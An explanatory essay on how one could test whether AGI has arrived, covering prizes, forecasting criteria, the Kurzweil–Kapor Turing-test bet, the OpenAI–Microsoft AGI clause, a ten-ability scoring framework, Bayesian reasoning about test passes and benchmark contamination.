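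Other accounts are less flattering. Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize* reports that the foundation had already changed the rules to require a cost of at most $1,000 per genome, and that only two teams had entered since recruitment began in 2011. LabCritics' *Genomics XPRIZE Becomes a Victim of Innovation* describes the machines then on the market as still "inching towards" the prize's goals. The industry may have met the older cost limit but not the newer one, and nobody can be sure about the accuracy without a trial. Still, sequencing had become far cheaper and faster, which was much of what the sponsor wanted, so a forecaster would have been wrong to treat the unclaimed prize as a sign of slow progress.

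Inventors can also reach a goal and choose not to compete. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 but, according to Davis and Davis, stayed out of contests for the next five years because they feared others would copy their aircraft. They worked on patents and looked for buyers instead. In France, the aviation enthusiasts Ernest Archdeacon and Henri Deutsch de la Meurthe offered 50,000 francs for the first flight around a one-kilometre circle. Henri Farman won it in January 1908, more than three years after Wilbur Wright flew a full circle over a field in Ohio.

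## Would a precise AGI test mark the capability that matters?

The ARC Prize Foundation never presented its puzzles as a test of whether AGI has arrived, but a forecasting website, two technologists with a bet, two companies with a contract and a group of researchers have all written down conditions for deciding that. Without such conditions, anyone can announce AGI. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the release of GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

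### Four tests and a long interview

Since January 2020, users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been predicting when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. The author of the question, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires one system to pass four tests. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of them as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026):

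| Test | Pass mark | Met, on Mollick's count? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably passes a test of the kind that would win Loebner's silver medal | Yes, by GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas | 90% on a hard set | Yes, by GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics | As good as the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the pages | Yes, by GPT-4 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | No |

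A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes common sense to understand, such as "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too narrow." The SAT is an American university entrance exam, and *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game from 1984.

Mollick credited three different models, but the question requires a single model. That may not matter much, since GPT-4.5 could probably have passed the Winograd and SAT tests. It is more doubtful that GPT-4.5 met the Turing test requirement. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Metaculus's administrators interpreted the silver-medal standard as requiring well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, and few of the interrogators who chose GPT-4.5 over a person had tried to do that.

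Even passing all four tasks would show less than the phrase "general AI" suggests. The question requires that the system can explain its answers, which is meant to rule out combining four separate programs. But a developer could satisfy that rule by training one language model on these four tasks, without making it any better at a fifth. The limit on playing time resembles Chollet's penalty for practice, though a model trained on decades of advice about the game hasn't really started from nothing.

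In October 2025, the forecasters' estimate for when all this would happen was 17 October 2027. By June 2026, the estimate on Metaculus had moved about eight months later, to 23 June 2028, despite rapid progress in AI. Over the same period, the estimate for a separate, more demanding question about general AI moved about four months earlier, to February 2033. One likely explanation is that forecasters were partly predicting whether anybody would bother to run these particular tests, since the contest behind the silver medal ended in 2019.

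The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor has much stricter judging. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains that Kurzweil bet on a machine passing by 2029 and Kapor bet against it. Under the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview one machine and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness must be at least as good as those of two of the three people. A machine that nobody could tell from a person might fail the second condition by bad luck, because it would be no more likely than the people to rank highly.

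Kurzweil has not tried to win his bet on easier terms. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges in 2014, he rejected the result, partly because the conversations lasted only five minutes (Daily Dot). The bet is still open. In October 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put the chance that a machine will pass at 85 percent.

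### A contract that needed a definition

For OpenAI and Microsoft, billions of dollars depended on the meaning of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their agreement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI" technologies to cover its costs. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

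Nobody had specified which work counted under that definition, how much of it was "most", or how much human help a highly autonomous system could have. OpenAI would gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. According to a report in The Information that Willison quotes, an unpublished 2023 agreement used a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

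A system's earnings are easier to check than its performance against human workers, but they are a poor proxy for intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. A very capable system might also earn little if competitors sold something similar and drove the price down.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Six months later, the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI. Under the new terms (Microsoft, 2026), the payments run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Microsoft's licence runs through 2032.

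Both companies had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. But they had good lawyers and a strong incentive to find a workable definition of AGI, and they chose dates instead. When reporters asked Brockman in September whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission or spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

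### Ten abilities, one score

Hendrycks and his co-authors tried to define AGI without reference to money. They call a system AGI if it matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they borrowed a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which mental abilities tend to go together. It gave them ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points:

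| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In the framework, puzzles like ARC's fall under reasoning about new problems, so even solving them perfectly would earn a model at most 10 points. The framework describes tasks and gives examples instead of fixing a set of questions, so testers can use new material and memorised answers are less useful. It also leaves more to the testers' judgement, so two testers could score the same model differently.

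The total can hide a serious weakness, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores. They acknowledge that a system could score 90 while being unable to store any new memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether anyone would call such a system generally intelligent, and objects that the framework tests each system only once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average with a measure that penalises uneven scores.

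A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, shows how much the method of combining them matters. A system with nine perfect scores and 10 percent for storing memories has a plain average of 91 percent but a geometric mean of 79 percent. If the memory score drops to 1 percent, the average barely moves, while the geometric mean falls to 63 percent. If the memory score is zero, so is the geometric mean. Psychology can suggest which abilities to test, but it doesn't settle how far strength in one should make up for weakness in another.

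The definition also leaves open how much a system has to do on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing the ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can pass by excelling at a favourable few. But the paper finds that the definition doesn't state whether answering when prompted is enough, which would matter a great deal to an employer who wants to hand over a whole project.

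### What different people need to know

Workers and employers mainly want to know when AI can do most paid jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Their AGI score leaves out physical work. People worried about a sudden acceleration are more interested in "Recursive AI", which could do the whole process of AI research without human help. A biosecurity official would want to know whether a system could engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

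Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of these capabilities may arrive before AGI and some after it. A system with no long-term memory and poor hearing might still be able to help design a virus. Another system could match an educated adult at everything the test measures and be no use in a virology laboratory, because most educated adults would be no use there. An official who waited for a score of 100 before checking for dangerous abilities could be years late.

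Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on obscure games, argues that a system able to learn unfamiliar tasks would be harder to assess before release, because it could acquire dangerous abilities afterwards. A high score on a test of learning like ARC-AGI-3 therefore gives the official a reason to test for specific dangers more often, even if it proves nothing about AGI.

### How much a pass should change the odds

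How far a pass should change someone's mind depends on how often systems pass without having the capability. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate with the capability / pass rate without it)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new system has the capability she cares about. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A system with the capability would pass the test 90 percent of the time. The result then depends on how easily other systems can pass:

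| | Easy to trick | Hard to trick |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the capability | 90% | 90% |
| Pass rate without it | 30% | 3% |
| Ratio | 3 | 30 |
| Odds after a pass | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Probability after a pass | 43% | 88% |

By the same calculation, if 20 of 100 systems have the capability, 18 of those 20 pass either test. On the test that is easy to trick, 24 of the other 80 also pass, so only 18 of the 42 passing systems have the capability. On the test that is harder to trick, only two or three of the 80 pass.

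Test designers who want a pass to be convincing should therefore worry most about false positives. If every capable system passed the weaker test, instead of 90 percent of them, the probability that a passing system is capable would rise only from 43 to 45 percent.

Opening the test to everyone also makes it more likely that a system without the capability will pass. If 20 such systems each have an independent 3 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 percent. The news that some AI has passed is therefore much weaker evidence of the capability than a pass by one system the tester chose beforehand.

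How to act on a 43 percent probability depends on the consequences of being wrong. It would be more than enough reason to check whether a system could help cause a pandemic, but not a good reason to cancel a contract worth billions. A single announcement that AGI has or hasn't arrived can't guide both decisions.

### When the test becomes a target

Nobody knows the real pass rates, and they can change. Few systems may be able to pass a new test without the capability it is meant to detect, but this may become much easier once developers have trained on its published questions, similar material, or advice about how to pass. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and it moves a test from the right-hand column of the table toward the left.

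OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws that came to light between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39 percent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. But anyone who saw only the perfect score would have badly overestimated how well Astra could exploit new flaws.

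Many tests are also weak before anyone games them. In the review by Bean and colleagues, barely half of the benchmark articles offered evidence of construct validity, and only about 16 percent used statistical methods to compare models. A benchmark may be valid without a validity check, but someone who picks a ready-made one to decide whether a goal has been met often has no published reason to trust it for that purpose.

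A test's name can add to confusion about what the test measures. After Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task," and expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world work.

### Tests that are hard to trick

Hidden questions, varied tasks and hostile judges all make a test harder to pass with tricks. A purpose-built entry makes sense when the designer knows the task in advance, as MacCready did. If a test draws on many kinds of unpublished problems, the easiest way to pass may be to build something that can solve them.

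Theoretical physicists made such a test in 2026, and Tabarrok (2026) quotes their summary in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*. They wrote 50 research-level problems, kept them unpublished, and gave them to commercial AI agents without hints. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for less than $3 per problem. It is hard to see how a joke, a persona or a memorised answer could have produced that score. OpenAI also sells Astra for writing, programming and office work, so it can't be a purpose-built entry like the *Spirit of St. Louis*.

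The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even harder to explain away, because no earlier proof existed for a model to be trained on. This 167-year-old conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that one of the company's unreleased models had proved it. The model's explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). The community behind Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified that the proof was correct.

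People had also long treated a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an informal finishing line for AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, as saying that people had named it in advance as the obvious warning sign. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the methods should carry over to anything a computer can test, including making better AI.

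But somebody had already stated the physics problems and the Riemann hypothesis exactly, and a right answer was recognisable, which isn't true of most work. Alpöge also guided the model with what Häggström calls judicious and patient prompting, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. These results are strong evidence of extraordinary ability in mathematics and physics. Other tests can help show how far that ability extends to other work.

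### Where the measures disagree

Astra's own results vary enormously with the type of task. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, compares several of them:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
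| AutomationBench | Carry out office processes | 41.4% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because each depends on how hard the testers made their tasks. But their order fits Marcus's prediction, as well as 吴's explanation that the model does best when the rules are clear and the answer can be checked, and fails more often when the work is long and the goal is vague.

EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for Astra, the release that began "the AGI era". GDPval tests models on professional tasks and is OpenAI's closest measure of AGI as the company defines it.

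These scores don't settle whether Astra could automate AI research. Yudkowsky predicts that methods that work in mathematics will carry over, and he may be right. Recursive AI would have to choose its own questions, run the experiments and build a better system without human help, so people who worry about it need a test of that whole process.

How long an AI can work alone also depends on how reliable it has to be. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if success half the time is good enough, but for only about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time. Even at 80 percent per stage, a job with five stages would go right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) unless somebody caught the mistakes. Huxiu also describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop by itself, fell behind on the rent, carelessly approved staff leave and lost $62,000 in four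 months.

### Capability before wide adoption

If AI could already do a large share of paid work, we might expect to see the effect in economic statistics. The figures Huxiu cites are mixed. A European Central Bank survey found that companies that use AI heavily were more likely to add staff, while employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than expected.

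Those figures are better evidence about the use of AI than about its abilities. Companies have to discover which jobs a model does well, connect it to their records, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Marine timekeepers also spread slowly after Harrison's trial. Employment also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI, so neither figure shows how much of the work a model could do.

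The cost of checking may explain much of the delay. In a hypothetical example, a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking it costs $60. If the AI succeeds 40 percent of the time and the freelancer does the rest, the average cost is 80 + 0.60 × 600, or $440, a saving of 27 percent. At a 20 percent success rate, the saving is only 7 percent. If checking costs $250, the average cost is $630 even at a 40 percent success rate, which is more than the freelancer charges. A company could then sensibly decline to use the AI, even though it completes 40 percent of the projects successfully.

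吴 cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's prediction that AGI will blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to find the turning point afterwards. If Karpathy is right, economic data will confirm the capability late and won't show when it arrived. An official responsible for preventing a pandemic can't wait for that data, because one person could do harm with a dangerous ability before it is widely adopted.

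### Several tests, real work and expert panels

Combining tests is the most obvious improvement. If three easily tricked tests each have a ratio of 3 and their errors are independent, passing all three multiplies the odds by 27. That would raise the official's estimate from 20 percent to 87 percent, nearly as high as passing the single test that was hard to trick. But if the same shortcut beats all three, the second and third passes add nothing, and her estimate should stay at 43 percent, where the first pass put it. FrontierMath and the physics problems both have exact answers, so they probably overlap a good deal. A mathematics test and a set of freelance projects would make a better pair.

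Averaging the results into one index brings back the problem of how to weight each test. On one composite index that noze reproduces, Astra came fourth, behind three Anthropic models, the same month OpenAI introduced it as the world's most intelligent model. Requiring a minimum score on each test prevents a high mathematics score from making up for poor office work, but it also makes false negatives more likely.

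Real paid work is a good test for people who care about AI's effect on jobs. A sponsor could take new projects from clients each month, keep them secret, and have the clients judge the results without knowing who did them. This would make it hard to train for the test. Clients might still miss errors in a report or a program, so the sponsor should also check whether the work held up some months later. Even then, a perfect record would be little evidence of whether the system could automate AI research or help build a weapon. Those abilities need their own tests, which can't use real attacks.

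Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage instead listed ten very different tasks. AGI Society reports that they would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The variety helps test generality, but the difficulty is disputed. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, and that Marcus had earlier helped write the ten-ability definition. Most educated adults would presumably fail a test that demanding, so failing it can't show that a system is below human level.

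A panel of experts could weigh evidence that no fixed rule had anticipated, such as a suspicious gap between scores on old and new questions, or ask for another test. But experts can't verify AGI without agreeing on what it is, and at present they don't agree. Panels also bring conflicts of interest, as Harrison found. Many of the people who know the most about AI work for the companies under review or own shares in them.

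These problems are easier to manage if the panel has a narrower job. A sponsor could ask whether a system can do a specific kind of work, with a stated reliability and amount of human help, instead of asking whether it is AGI. The panel would publish its standard before seeing any results, choose fresh tasks at short notice, and give a probability with its reasons. An employer and a biosecurity official could then each act on the answer that concerned them, at whatever probability their own risks required.
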